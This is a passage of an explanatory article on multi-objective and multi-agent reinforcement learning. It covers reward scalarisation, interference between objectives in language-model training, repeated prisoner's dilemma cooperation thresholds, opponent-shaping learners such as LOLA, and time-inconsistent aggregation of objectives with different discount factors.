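| Breakable Bottles | 6.54, then 36.00 | 1.81, then 36.00 | 1.48, then 27.42 |
| Doors | 4.38, then 43.00 | 3.87, then 43.00 | −0.47, then 25.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99, then 43.64 | 27.09, then 43.63 | 28.76, then 43.70 |
| Sokoban | −10.29, then 4.36 | 10.76, then 40.00 | −14.97, then −4.00 |

SFELLA beat the threshold rule during learning on three tasks and matched it afterwards on the same three. In Sokoban it did far worse even after training, contrary to the abstract's claim that it reached the same optimal performance. The agent there has to get past a box, either by a short route that pushes the box permanently into a corner or by a longer one that leaves it movable. SFELLA's average of 4.36 is about what one would expect if a fifth of the runs ended on the longer route. When the researchers multiplied the side-effect reward by 10, SFELLA reached 40 as well,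 so the failure had a lot to do with how the rewards were scaled. They had predicted that SFELLA would handle changes of scale better than a threshold, but report that the results went against this.

SFELLA has a clearer advantage over an older loss-averse formula, which uses the exponential for gains too, so that extra gains soon count for almost nothing. Smith and colleagues tested both in a world with food, water and gold, raising the value of gold step by step. The SFELLA agent collected much more gold but slightly less food and water, while the agent with the older formula largely ignored the gold.

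### Averaging before or after

So far each policy has always led to the same result. Suppose the shop and the supplier can also flip a coin to choose between A and B, and the owner's utility is the smaller of the two gains. The coin flip's average result is (5, 5). If the owner applies the utility to these averages, the flip scores 5, which beats C's 4. Each flip ends in either (10, 0) or (0, 10), though, and the smaller gain is 0 in both cases. If the owner applies the utility to each outcome first and then averages, the flip scores 0 and C ranks higher.

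Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal-form games*, call utility applied to averages "scalarised expected returns" and utility averaged over outcomes "expected scalarised returns". Applying utility to averages is right when the same choice recurs and the user cares about the average over many rounds. The shop and the supplier will both do well if they flip the coin every week for years, but if they flip it once, for the only season the supplier can afford to lose, the owner should average utility over outcomes. With a weighted sum, both methods give the same result, so equal weights score the coin flip 5 either way.

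When several agents choose, the order can decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists, meaning a stable result in which no agent gains by changing course alone. A strategy may be random, such as playing each of two moves half the time. Rădulescu and colleagues constructed a game in which two agents each choose left, middle or right and both receive the same pair of scores:

| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: middle | Agent 2: right |
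|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: left** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Agent 1: middle** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Agent 1: right** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Agent 1's utility is the sum of the squared scores, which favours uneven results, while Agent 2's is the product of the scores, which favours even ones.

If the agents apply their utilities to each outcome, every pair of scores becomes a single utility for each agent, making the game an ordinary one, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, agent 2 always plays middle and agent 1 plays left or right with equal probability. The outcome is always (3, 1) or (1, 3), and both give agent 1 a utility of 10 and agent 2 a utility of 3.

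If they apply their utilities to averages, the same strategies give (2, 2), which has a utility of only 8 for agent 1. Agent 1 does better by always playing left, which gives (3, 1) and a utility of 10. Agent 2 then switches to right, which restores (2, 2) and raises its own utility from 3 to 4. Agent 1 switches again, and so on. The game has no equilibrium because agent 2 can always even out a lopsided average and agent 1 can always make an even one lopsided. In 100 simulations of 10,000 rounds, learning agents kept cycling. This happens because agent 1 prefers lopsided results, and a mixture of two lopsided results can be even. If both agents used a utility that favours balance, such as the smaller of the two scores, an equilibrium would always exist.

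A shared signal can help agents coordinate. Rădulescu and colleagues tested a signal that recommended left to agent 1 three quarters of the time and right otherwise, and always recommended middle to agent 2. The agents learned to follow the signal when they judged their average results separately for each recommendation, but drifted away from it when they judged their average results across all recommendations. For trading agents, this means the period over which they average their results can affect whether an agreement lasts.

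### Is one reward number enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) see no need for separate scores. They hypothesise that maximising a single reward can produce intelligence and its abilities, and they note that one number can represent weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had set separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames, and struggled to fit the parts together. AlphaZero learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence without anyone choosing weights, because each of these mattered only as far as it helped to win.

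In Go, though, everyone agrees on what winning is, while the shop and the supplier have no agreed result that would determine the right balance between A, B and C.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward limits which trade-offs an agent can pursue. They note that weighted sums miss the concave regions and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. They accept that one reward may be enough for abilities such as imitation, but not for social intelligence, where an agent may want to persuade a partner now and still keep that partner's trust.

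The concave regions are evidence against weighted sums, but not against every single-number reward. A designer could reward the agent at the end of the season with the smaller of the two gains, and the agent would choose C. Single numbers can also represent a lexicographic ordering of three options, since 3, 2 and 1 can represent any ranking of them. They can't do so when both objectives can take any value on a continuous scale. Each value of the first objective would then need its own separate interval of numbers for the second, and the number line doesn't have room for that many intervals.

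The coin flip is a stronger reason to keep the scores separate. If the owner cares about the smaller of the two average gains, the flip between A and B is better than A, B or C. But if each outcome carries a single reward, the expected reward of the flip lies between the rewards for A and B, so no choice of rewards can make the agent prefer the flip to both. The designer would have to wait many seasons and then reward the average gains.

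Vamplew and colleagues also have a practical argument, which may be their best. At a weight of 0.7 on the shop's gain, A scores 7. If the owner's priorities change and the weight drops to 0.3, an agent that has learned only the 7 can't work out A's new score and has to learn again, whereas an agent that has learned (10, 0) can recalculate at once.

Each side also claims to have the more general theory. Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a specialised problem that a general solution would cover. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is just a vector of length one. They are right about the mathematics, but that doesn't tell anyone which kind of agent learns better. They also cite animals, in which pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. (Objectives with different time horizons cause problems of their own.)

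### When training improves the total and harms a part

A combined score can rise during training while one of its objectives gets worse, even if that objective has a positive weight. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied this in language models, which developers often train on several rewards at once. In one experiment, they rewarded models for answering maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. They counted interference when one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. Across ten training methods on three small models, this happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy fell in all 19.

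One of these models finished at an accuracy of 0.359 when trained on an equal-weight sum of the objectives and 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone, so most of the decline came from training on the objectives together. In a separate test on summaries, the model's output shrank from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 4, and coverage of the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

To explain the decline, Lu and Jiang derive a rule for small training steps:

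$$\text{change in the average of } r_m \;\approx\; \eta \,\text{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

Here $r_m$ is the reward for one objective, $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ is the step size. The covariance is positive if outputs with a high combined score also tend to do well on that objective. Suppose the shop's agent chooses A half the time and C half the time, and trains on an equal-weight sum. A scores 5 and C scores 4, so training makes the agent choose A more often. The supplier gets 0 from A and 4 from C, and the covariance between its gain and the combined score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (4 − 0) × (4 − 5) = −1. A step of size 0.1 therefore lowers the supplier's average gain from 2 to about 1.9, and further steps push it towards 0 while the combined score keeps rising.

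This rule explains only some of the declines. In an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts, and it did get slightly worse. But the covariance for accuracy on the maths problems was almost never negative, and accuracy still fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36. The choice of model also matters. Eighteen of the 19 cases came from two Qwen2.5 models, while a Qwen3 model improved on all three objectives under most methods. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives if a model starts with little probability on the best answers. Their mathematical analysis supports this but gives only sufficient conditions for training to go well.

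Using a different formula does not reliably prevent interference either. A smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarisation also lost accuracy on the Qwen2.5 models. On one of them, it still finished with slightly higher accuracy than Lu and Jiang's proposed method, but its answers were three to four times as long.

The COVER method monitors the covariance for each objective and raises the objective's weight whenever the covariance drops below a target. At the highest target tested, the fall in accuracy from its peak shrank from 0.149 to 0.101 and final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. By the end, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so part of the benefit may come simply from giving accuracy more weight. COVER didn't prevent the collapse of the summaries, and on a larger model only one of the targets reliably helped.

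Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that fixed weighted sums get stuck at poor compromises because the pulls of different objectives cancel out. Their method reduces the penalty for harming one objective while the others gain enough from it, and restores the penalty as those gains run out. A Llama model trained this way to be helpful and harmless averaged 7.49 in ratings by another language model, compared with 7.03 for the best rival method that also balanced both objectives. This method may let an objective get worse for a while, whereas COVER would tend to intervene when the decline starts. Neither team tested the other's method, so it isn't known when a temporary loss is worth accepting.

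## When does cooperation pay for an agent that counts only its own gains?

An agent that gives no weight to the supplier's welfare may still pay its bills if it is patient enough. When the shop and the supplier trade every week with no fixed end, a short calculation gives exactly how patient the agent must be.

### How patient the agent has to be

Suppose the supplier ships good stock until the first time the shop withholds payment, and ships seconds for ever after. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. As before, each side gets 2 a week if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a side that defects on a cooperator gets 3. Let $d$ be the discount factor per week. Paying every week is worth

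$$2 + 2d + 2d^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-d}$$

Once it has squeezed the supplier, the agent does best to go on withholding payment, since paying for seconds earns 0. Squeezing is therefore worth

$$3 + d + d^2 + \dots = 3 + \frac{d}{1-d}$$

Multiplying both totals by $1-d$ gives 2 for paying and $3-2d$ for squeezing, so paying is at least as good when $d$ is 0.5 or more.

| Discount factor | Paying every week | Squeezing |
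|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 102 |

For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

$$d \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

where $T$ (temptation) is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, $R$ (reward) is the payoff for mutual cooperation and $P$ (punishment) is the payoff for mutual defection. If stolen stock were hard to resell, so that $T$ was only 2.2, the threshold would fall to 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. If bad relations still left the shop with 1.8 a week, it would rise to 1/1.2, or 0.83. An agent that also gave weight to the supplier's gains would need less patience.

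The weight $d$ that an agent gives to future gains is its discount factor multiplied by the probability that the trade continues. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a continuation probability of 0.5 has a $d$ of only 0.45, so it takes the short-term gain instead of cooperating.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

The threshold shows that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium when the deals repeat. Under the more general folk theorem, almost any average result the game allows can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than it could secure against a hostile partner. The shop can always secure 1 a week by withholding payment, and the supplier can secure 1 by shipping substandard goods.

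Mutual cooperation passes this test, but so do much less fair arrangements. The shop could squeeze the supplier every third week and threaten to stop paying for good if the supplier objects. The shop would then average (2 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.33 and the supplier (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.33. A patient supplier would accept this, because it would average only 1 if the shop carried out its threat.

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are, since neither side gains by cooperating alone. Patience therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the theorem doesn't explain how two agents would arrive at one equilibrium instead of another. It also doesn't account for outsiders, such as the customers of two shops that use the same threats to enforce a price-fixing agreement.

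### Why a known last deal is a problem

The earlier example with three weekly orders assumed that the supplier would ship good stock until the shop squeezed it. Against such a supplier, the agent does better by paying twice and squeezing in the last week. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 2 + 1.8 + 0.81 × 3 = 6.23, compared with 5.42 for paying all three times.

A supplier that foresees this will ship seconds in the third week. But if both sides will defect in the third week anyway, neither loses anything in that week by defecting in the second. The same argument applies to the first week, so cooperation never starts. It also rules out cooperation over two hundred weeks, at any discount factor.

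The argument holds only if both sides know which deal is the last, reason all the way back from it, and expect each other to do the same. If every deal has some chance of leading to another, there is no known last deal to reason back from, and the patience threshold applies again.

### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Grim trigger responds to a partner's first defection by defecting in every later round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, so it punishes a single defection for only one round. Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments held by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

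*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first tournament, whose entrants were mainly experts in game theory. Each of the 14 programs played 200-round matches against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. In each round, a player scored 5 for defecting against a cooperator ($T$), 3 for mutual cooperation ($R$), 1 for mutual defection ($P$) and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points a match. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would have scored 600 each.

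In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) reported the second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the results of the first but didn't know how long the matches would last. Tit-for-tat won again. All but one of the top fifteen programs were "nice", meaning that they never defected first, and all but one of the bottom fifteen were not.

With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent must be more patient to benefit from cooperating with tit-for-tat than with grim trigger. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gets 5 and then 0, whereas cooperating twice would have earned 3 and 3. Cooperation is therefore the better choice only if $3 + 3d \ge 5$, so $d$ must be at least 2/3, compared with 0.5 under grim trigger. The second tournament was well above this threshold, since its rules gave each round a 99.65% chance of leading to another.

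It is open to dispute how much credit tit-for-tat deserves. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which mostly plays tit-for-tat but can escape endless retaliation, won another 31%. A different strategy could quite easily have won Axelrod's tournament, though it would probably have been similar to tit-for-tat.

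Rapoport (Amnon, not Anatol), Seale and Colman (2015) are more critical of tit-for-tat in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*. They note that it comes last in the first tournament if one counts matches won, because it can never outscore its partner. That matters little to an agent that wants a high total and doesn't care about beating its supplier. They also tried every way of splitting the programs into three groups whose winners met in a final, and tit-for-tat won only 11% of these two-stage tournaments. But the finals were mostly between nice programs, whose matches with each other all ended within a few points of 600, so tiny differences decided them. The eight nice programs together won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments. These results weaken the case for tit-for-tat in particular but still support not defecting first.

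The best amount of forgiveness also depends on the other entrants. A program that defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. One opponent there tended to defect every other round and never twice in a row, so the program never punished it.

### Mistakes, hidden actions and new partners

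Suppose both sides play tit-for-tat and the bank loses one payment. The next week, the supplier ships poor stock, while the shop, which has received good stock, pays. The week after, the supplier ships good stock and the shop withholds payment. They keep taking turns to cheat, so each averages 1.5 instead of 2. Another mistake may restore cooperation, or it may start permanent defection. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each cell of the payoff table, and each side still averages 1.5, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

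More forgiveness helps, up to a point. If the supplier overlooks half of all squeezes, a shop that squeezes every week earns 3 half the time and 1 the other half. That averages 2, the same as honest trade. For honest trade to earn more, the supplier has to overlook fewer than half, even if the shop is very patient.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. In some tournaments, noise flipped some of the players' moves. No strategy did well in every setting, and earlier winners such as tit-for-tat no longer ranked near the top. Generous strategies did better when there was noise, and strategies that were quick to retaliate did better in short matches. The best performers tended to cooperate about as often as the other strategies in their tournament. An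 agent's designer therefore needs to know something about its likely partners before choosing a strategy.

Hidden actions are a different problem from mistakes. Perhaps the shop can blame a short payment on a damaged crate, and the supplier sees through this only some of the time. Let $q$ be the chance that the supplier detects a squeeze, and suppose it responds with grim trigger when it does. Squeezing once gains the shop 1 now, and with probability $q$ it costs 1 in every later week. Paying is at least as good when

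$$\frac{dq}{1-d} \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad d \ge \frac{1}{1+q}$$

If the supplier always notices, the threshold is 0.5 as before. If it notices one squeeze in four, the threshold is 0.8, and at one in ten it is 0.91. (This assumes that the supplier never punishes an innocent shop. If it sometimes does, honest trade is worth less too.)

Changing partners weakens retaliation by delaying it. If the shop buys from ten suppliers in turn, and each remembers only its own deals, a cheated supplier can't respond for ten weeks. At a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the discount factor between meetings is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, which is below the threshold. With a single regular supplier, it would be 0.9, and the same agent would pay.

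### What reputation needs

Reputation lets partners respond to how an agent has treated others. If the ten suppliers kept a shared record, the next supplier could respond the following week, and the relevant discount factor would be 0.9 again.

For this to work, the record has to stay attached to the agent, because a shop that can register under a new name for free can escape its record. The record also has to reach the next supplier before the deal, and it has to be accurate, since a false accusation does more damage when it is shared. Suppliers need a reason to act on the record, because turning down a paying customer loses them a sale. The record also has to include the reason for a refusal. Otherwise, a supplier that refuses to serve a known cheat looks like a defector and damages its own reputation.

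In *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents*, Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2014) studied agents whose partners keep changing. The agents all estimate the same quantity from noisy measurements, and the network pairs neighbours at random in each period. An agent benefits from receiving its partner's estimate, but sending its own uses resources. Without a record of past behaviour, not sharing is the best choice whatever the partner does. Sharing becomes worthwhile when agents have a score that summarises a neighbour's past actions, which they use to predict whether that neighbour will share in return. When communication uses a lot of resources, the network does better than one whose agents always share, presumably because the agents stop sending estimates that no longer justify the resources used.

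The agents in this model judge their neighbours from successive interactions, so they have to meet more than once. The model is less informative about a shop that deals with strangers, where someone else would have to supply a record of past behaviour and might have reasons to falsify it.

### Why a learning agent can miss a cooperative outcome

An agent that learns by trial and error may not discover cooperation even when cooperating would benefit it. A common approach is independent learning, in which each agent improves its own policy and treats its partner as part of the environment.

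Suppose that early in training, the supplier ships good stock half the time, whatever the shop did before. Paying earns the shop 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 a week, and withholding earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. The shop's agent learns to withhold, which is correct at any discount factor as long as the supplier's policy stays the same. But the supplier is also learning, and it finds that shipping seconds earns it more, so both end up defecting.

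A higher discount factor doesn't help here. It gives later weeks more weight, but the shop forecasts those weeks from the supplier's current policy and leaves out how its own behaviour will change what the supplier learns. A patient independent learner could have learned to cooperate with a supplier that already played tit-for-tat, but reciprocity is hard to start when neither side reciprocates yet.

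### Learning rules that anticipate the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually known as LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. An independent learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent adjusts it to raise

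$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the partner's next learning step, in the direction that raises the partner's own return fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of that step. Because $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the agent can take into account how its own policy changes what the partner learns.

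The example of the shop and its supplier shows why LOLA favours reciprocity. Suppose the shop pays with probability $p$ if last week's stock was good and $q$ if it was bad. Supplying good stock instead of seconds costs the supplier 1 this week, but raises the chance of payment next week by $p - q$. A payment is worth 2 to the supplier, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the future benefit is $1.8(p-q)$. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, the benefit is 0, and the supplier's next learning step is towards seconds. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.1, the benefit is 1.44, and the step is towards good stock. If the shop is an independent learner, it ignores this effect on the supplier's learning when it adjusts $p$ and $q$. A LOLA agent has a reason to widen the gap between them, which is largest under tit-for-tat, where $p = 1$ and $q = 0$.

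LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). But each agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn. LOLA can also push agents away from stable solutions. *LOQA* (2024) describes a later variant that combines LOLA with a more stable method that has strong convergence guarantees.

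LOLA's advantage doesn't carry over to every task either. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a test with a collective reward in which LOLA could solve the task but was no more stable or successful overall than plain policy gradients, the basic method it extends. Agents learned more reliably with a simpler correction term, which doesn't need access to the partner's policy but does rely on an assumption about how the shared reward breaks down into factors.

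Another family of methods lets an agent plan over many of its partner's learning steps. This usually requires one agent to learn slowly while the other learns fast. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) avoided these fixed roles in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are neural networks that read the whole history of a match, so they can adapt to a partner during the match even though their parameters don't change until later. In training, each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against simple partners with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had.

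With this mixture, the agents learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. They ended in mutual defection when they trained only against each other, and also when the researchers told them who their partner was. The result held for a standard learning method and for a new one that predicts how the match will continue, with ten random starts. (For the new method, removing the fixed partners also meant removing its initial training on matches between such partners, so that comparison changed two things at once.)

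Weis and colleagues explain the result through extortion, a way of getting a partner to cooperate while keeping the larger share. Training with varied partners teaches an agent to identify its partner and respond in the most profitable way. That makes the agent easy to manipulate, because a partner can make giving in the most profitable response. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

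So far, the evidence comes from one simple game and small networks. The matches also had a fixed length, and the researchers relied on the networks being too small to exploit the last round, so a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end. The frozen agent's results also suggest that an agent that adapts quickly to its partner may cooperate readily and still gain less than its partner, like the supplier that tolerates being squeezed every third week.

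## What goes wrong when objectives have different time horizons?

The patience threshold for repeated trade is based on the assumption that an agent uses one discount factor for everything it values, but a designer might reasonably want several. For example, a shop that is short of cash needs money much more this week than next month, but values a good relationship with a supplier about equally at both times. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each objective its own discount factor. Problems arise when an agent adds such objectives together and then replans as time passes.

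### The Procrastinator's Peril

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that either works or plays each day. A day of play pays 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work pays 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its discounted play to its discounted work:

| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
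|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, so the agent plays. The next day it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and puts off work until the following day. This repeats every day, so the agent never works, which is the worst plan in the table.

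Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it intends to work. When tomorrow comes, it values playing at 0.5 and working at 0.3, so it prefers to play. Its preference changes even though it has learned nothing new and made no arithmetic error on either day.

Suppose the shop's agent can spend each week either on rush orders, which bring in cash, or on setting up a shared ordering system with the supplier, which builds the partnership. With the same numbers, each week it takes rush orders and schedules the shared system for the following week. An owner who checks the agent's plan will always see that work on the shared system is due to start the next week. The agent does rank this plan highest at the time, so it isn't deceiving the owner.

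More patience about the partnership doesn't help. With a discount factor of 0.99, building it every week would be worth 30, but rush orders would still score higher this week, 0.5 to 0.3. Foresight doesn't help either. If the agent correctly predicts that it will take rush orders next week whatever it does now, it simply loses 0.2 by spending this week on the partnership. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar result from economics, in which people who give extra weight to the present save too little even if they foresee their own future choices.

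A binding commitment helps. This week, the agent slightly prefers to spend next week on the partnership, so it would sign a contract that starts next week and imposes a penalty of a little over 0.2 for every week it doesn't work on the partnership. Next week, the penalty will outweigh the extra 0.2 from rush orders. The contract raises the value of the agent's future from 1.00 to 3.20, so the agent would benefit from signing as long as it gave up less than 2.20 to do so.

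### What a consistent agent would have to satisfy

Pitis shows that no formula for combining the two values, whether a sum or something else, can avoid the problem if it has to meet a short list of requirements.

The agent must be rational in the sense of expected-utility theory. Its ranking of plans has no cycles and extends sensibly to lotteries over plans. For example, if the agent prefers one plan to another, it still does when both have the same chance of being replaced by a third plan. Any plan, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough.

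The agent must also be dynamically consistent, which means that, unlike the procrastinator, it ranks tomorrow's options the same way today as it will tomorrow.

Pareto indifference requires the agent to rank two plans equally if they are equally good on every objective. This condition is weak because it doesn't require the agent to prefer a plan that is better on every objective. Pitis wanted to allow for preferences that should count negatively, such as a sociopath's.

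Finally, two technical conditions require that the method work for any set of objectives, including conflicting ones with different discount factors, and that every objective be able to affect the ranking.

John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem shows why a cleverer formula is hard to find. If each objective's ranking and the combined ranking all obey expected-utility theory, and Pareto indifference holds, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant. Roughly, this is because the value of a lottery is an average, and a combined value that depends only on the separate values can average in the same way only if it is linear. The weights must also be the same in every situation. The procrastinator's sum has this form, with a fixed weight of 1 on each objective.

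### Why the discount factors have to be equal

Suppose two plans are the same today and differ from tomorrow onwards. Let $x$ be the first plan's advantage on play and $y$ its advantage on work, both valued from tomorrow. The objectives have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

Today, the agent discounts each advantage by that objective's own factor and gets $w_1\gamma_1 x + w_2\gamma_2 y$. Tomorrow, with the same weights, it will get $w_1 x + w_2 y$. If the agent is dynamically consistent, today's figure must be tomorrow's figure multiplied by some positive discount factor for the combined value, $\gamma_\Sigma$:

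$$w_1\gamma_1 x + w_2\gamma_2 y = \gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1 x + w_2 y)$$

This has to hold for every pair of plans. If two plans tie on work, then $y = 0$ and so $\gamma_1 = \gamma_\Sigma$; if two plans tie on play, then $x = 0$ and so $\gamma_2 = \gamma_\Sigma$. The two objectives must therefore have the same discount factor, which contradicts the requirement that the method work for any objectives.

The proof requires pairs of plans that tie on one objective but not on the other, and we can construct them with lotteries. Suppose three plans rank first, second and third for play and in the reverse order for work. Some lottery between the first and third plans ties with the second for play, but it won't also tie for work unless the numbers happen to be symmetrical.

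In the example, playing instead of working tomorrow has $x = 0.5$ and $y = -0.3$. The left side is 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02. The right side is $0.2\gamma_\Sigma$, which is positive for any positive discount factor, so the two sides cannot be equal.

Economists had already found much the same conflict between people who share an income. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) imagine a household of two people, Constantine with a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience with 0.8. They choose by adding up their discounted values. Getting 10 today is worth 20 to them together, and getting 15 tomorrow is worth 15 × 1.3 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both payments are a day further off, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv prove that, under their definition of consistency, any method that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't just follow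 one person is inconsistent.

### Letting the weights change

The way out is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. (Rewards that depend on history are the "non-Markovian rewards" of Pitis's title.) After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. Applied to the example, this gives:

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Value of playing | Value of working | Choice |
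|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Play |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 | Work |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 | Work |

The gap keeps widening, so the agent works from then on and gets the 3.20 it planned on. On day 2 it uses the same figures, 0.25 and 0.27, that it used for that day when planning.

An agent could achieve this by remembering everything it has done, but with two actions there are over a billion possible histories of 30 days. Pitis instead adds one weight per objective to what the agent observes. At each step, the agent multiplies objective $i$'s weight by $\gamma_i/\gamma_\Sigma$. The theory doesn't determine $\gamma_\Sigma$, which scales all the weights alike and so doesn't affect the choice on any given day. Pitis suggests using the highest individual discount factor, or making the weights sum to 1, but treats this as an open ethical question.

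Pitis describes the remedy as keeping track of past play. But with constant discount factors, the weights depend only on how many days have passed, so an agent that happened to work on day 1 would still work on day 2 and never get its day of play.

The same rule appears in research on hyperbolic discounting, where the value of a reward $t$ steps away is divided by $1 + kt$ for some positive $k$. Value falls steeply at first and more slowly later, which fits the behaviour of people and animals better than a constant discount factor. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, explain this pattern as a result of uncertainty about risk. Suppose the agent doesn't know how likely the supplier is to close in any given week. Each possible survival probability acts as a discount factor, and averaging over them can produce a hyperbolic curve.

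Every week the supplier survives is evidence that the risk is low. After each one, an agent that follows Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each possible survival probability by that probability, just as Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor. An agent that starts each week with its original weights ignores this evidence, and it can keep changing its mind like the procrastinator.

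Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, trained agents with hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari video games. The agents that updated their weights beat those that didn't in 39 of the games, with a median improvement of 18%. The experiment shows that inconsistency can harm learning, though there were only three runs per game. It doesn't test a trade-off between objectives, because each game has a single reward.

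### Commitments that wear off

A fully consistent agent follows the first day's preferences forever, and the objective with the highest discount factor gradually dominates its decisions. Suppose the shop's gains and the supplier's start with equal weights, but the supplier needs money sooner, so its weekly discount factor is 0.90 and the shop's is 0.95. After a year, the supplier's gains count for only about 6% as much as the shop's, which the owner may not have wanted.

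One of the two compromises Pitis proposes is N-step commitment, in which the agent follows the changing weights for N steps and then resets them. In the example, the agent plays on the first day of each period and works on the others. A ten-day commitment is worth about 3.04 on day 1, which is better than always working. A five-day commitment is worth only about 2.78, because the agent plays too often. The agent is inconsistent at every reset, because it overrides what it had earlier planned for that day.

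Historical discounting avoids the sudden resets by mixing some of the original weight back in at every step. If $y_i$ is the number the agent stores for objective $i$ and $w_i$ is that objective's current starting weight, the update is

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\, y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma} + (1-\eta)\,w_i$$

where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. With $\gamma_\Sigma$ at 0.9 and $\eta$ at 0.95, the number for play drops from 1 to 0.58 after the first day. Playing is then worth 0.29 and working 0.30, so the agent works, and it goes on working as the number falls towards 0.11. At an $\eta$ of 0.5, the number never drops below 0.69. Playing is always worth at least 0.35, so the agent procrastinates for ever.

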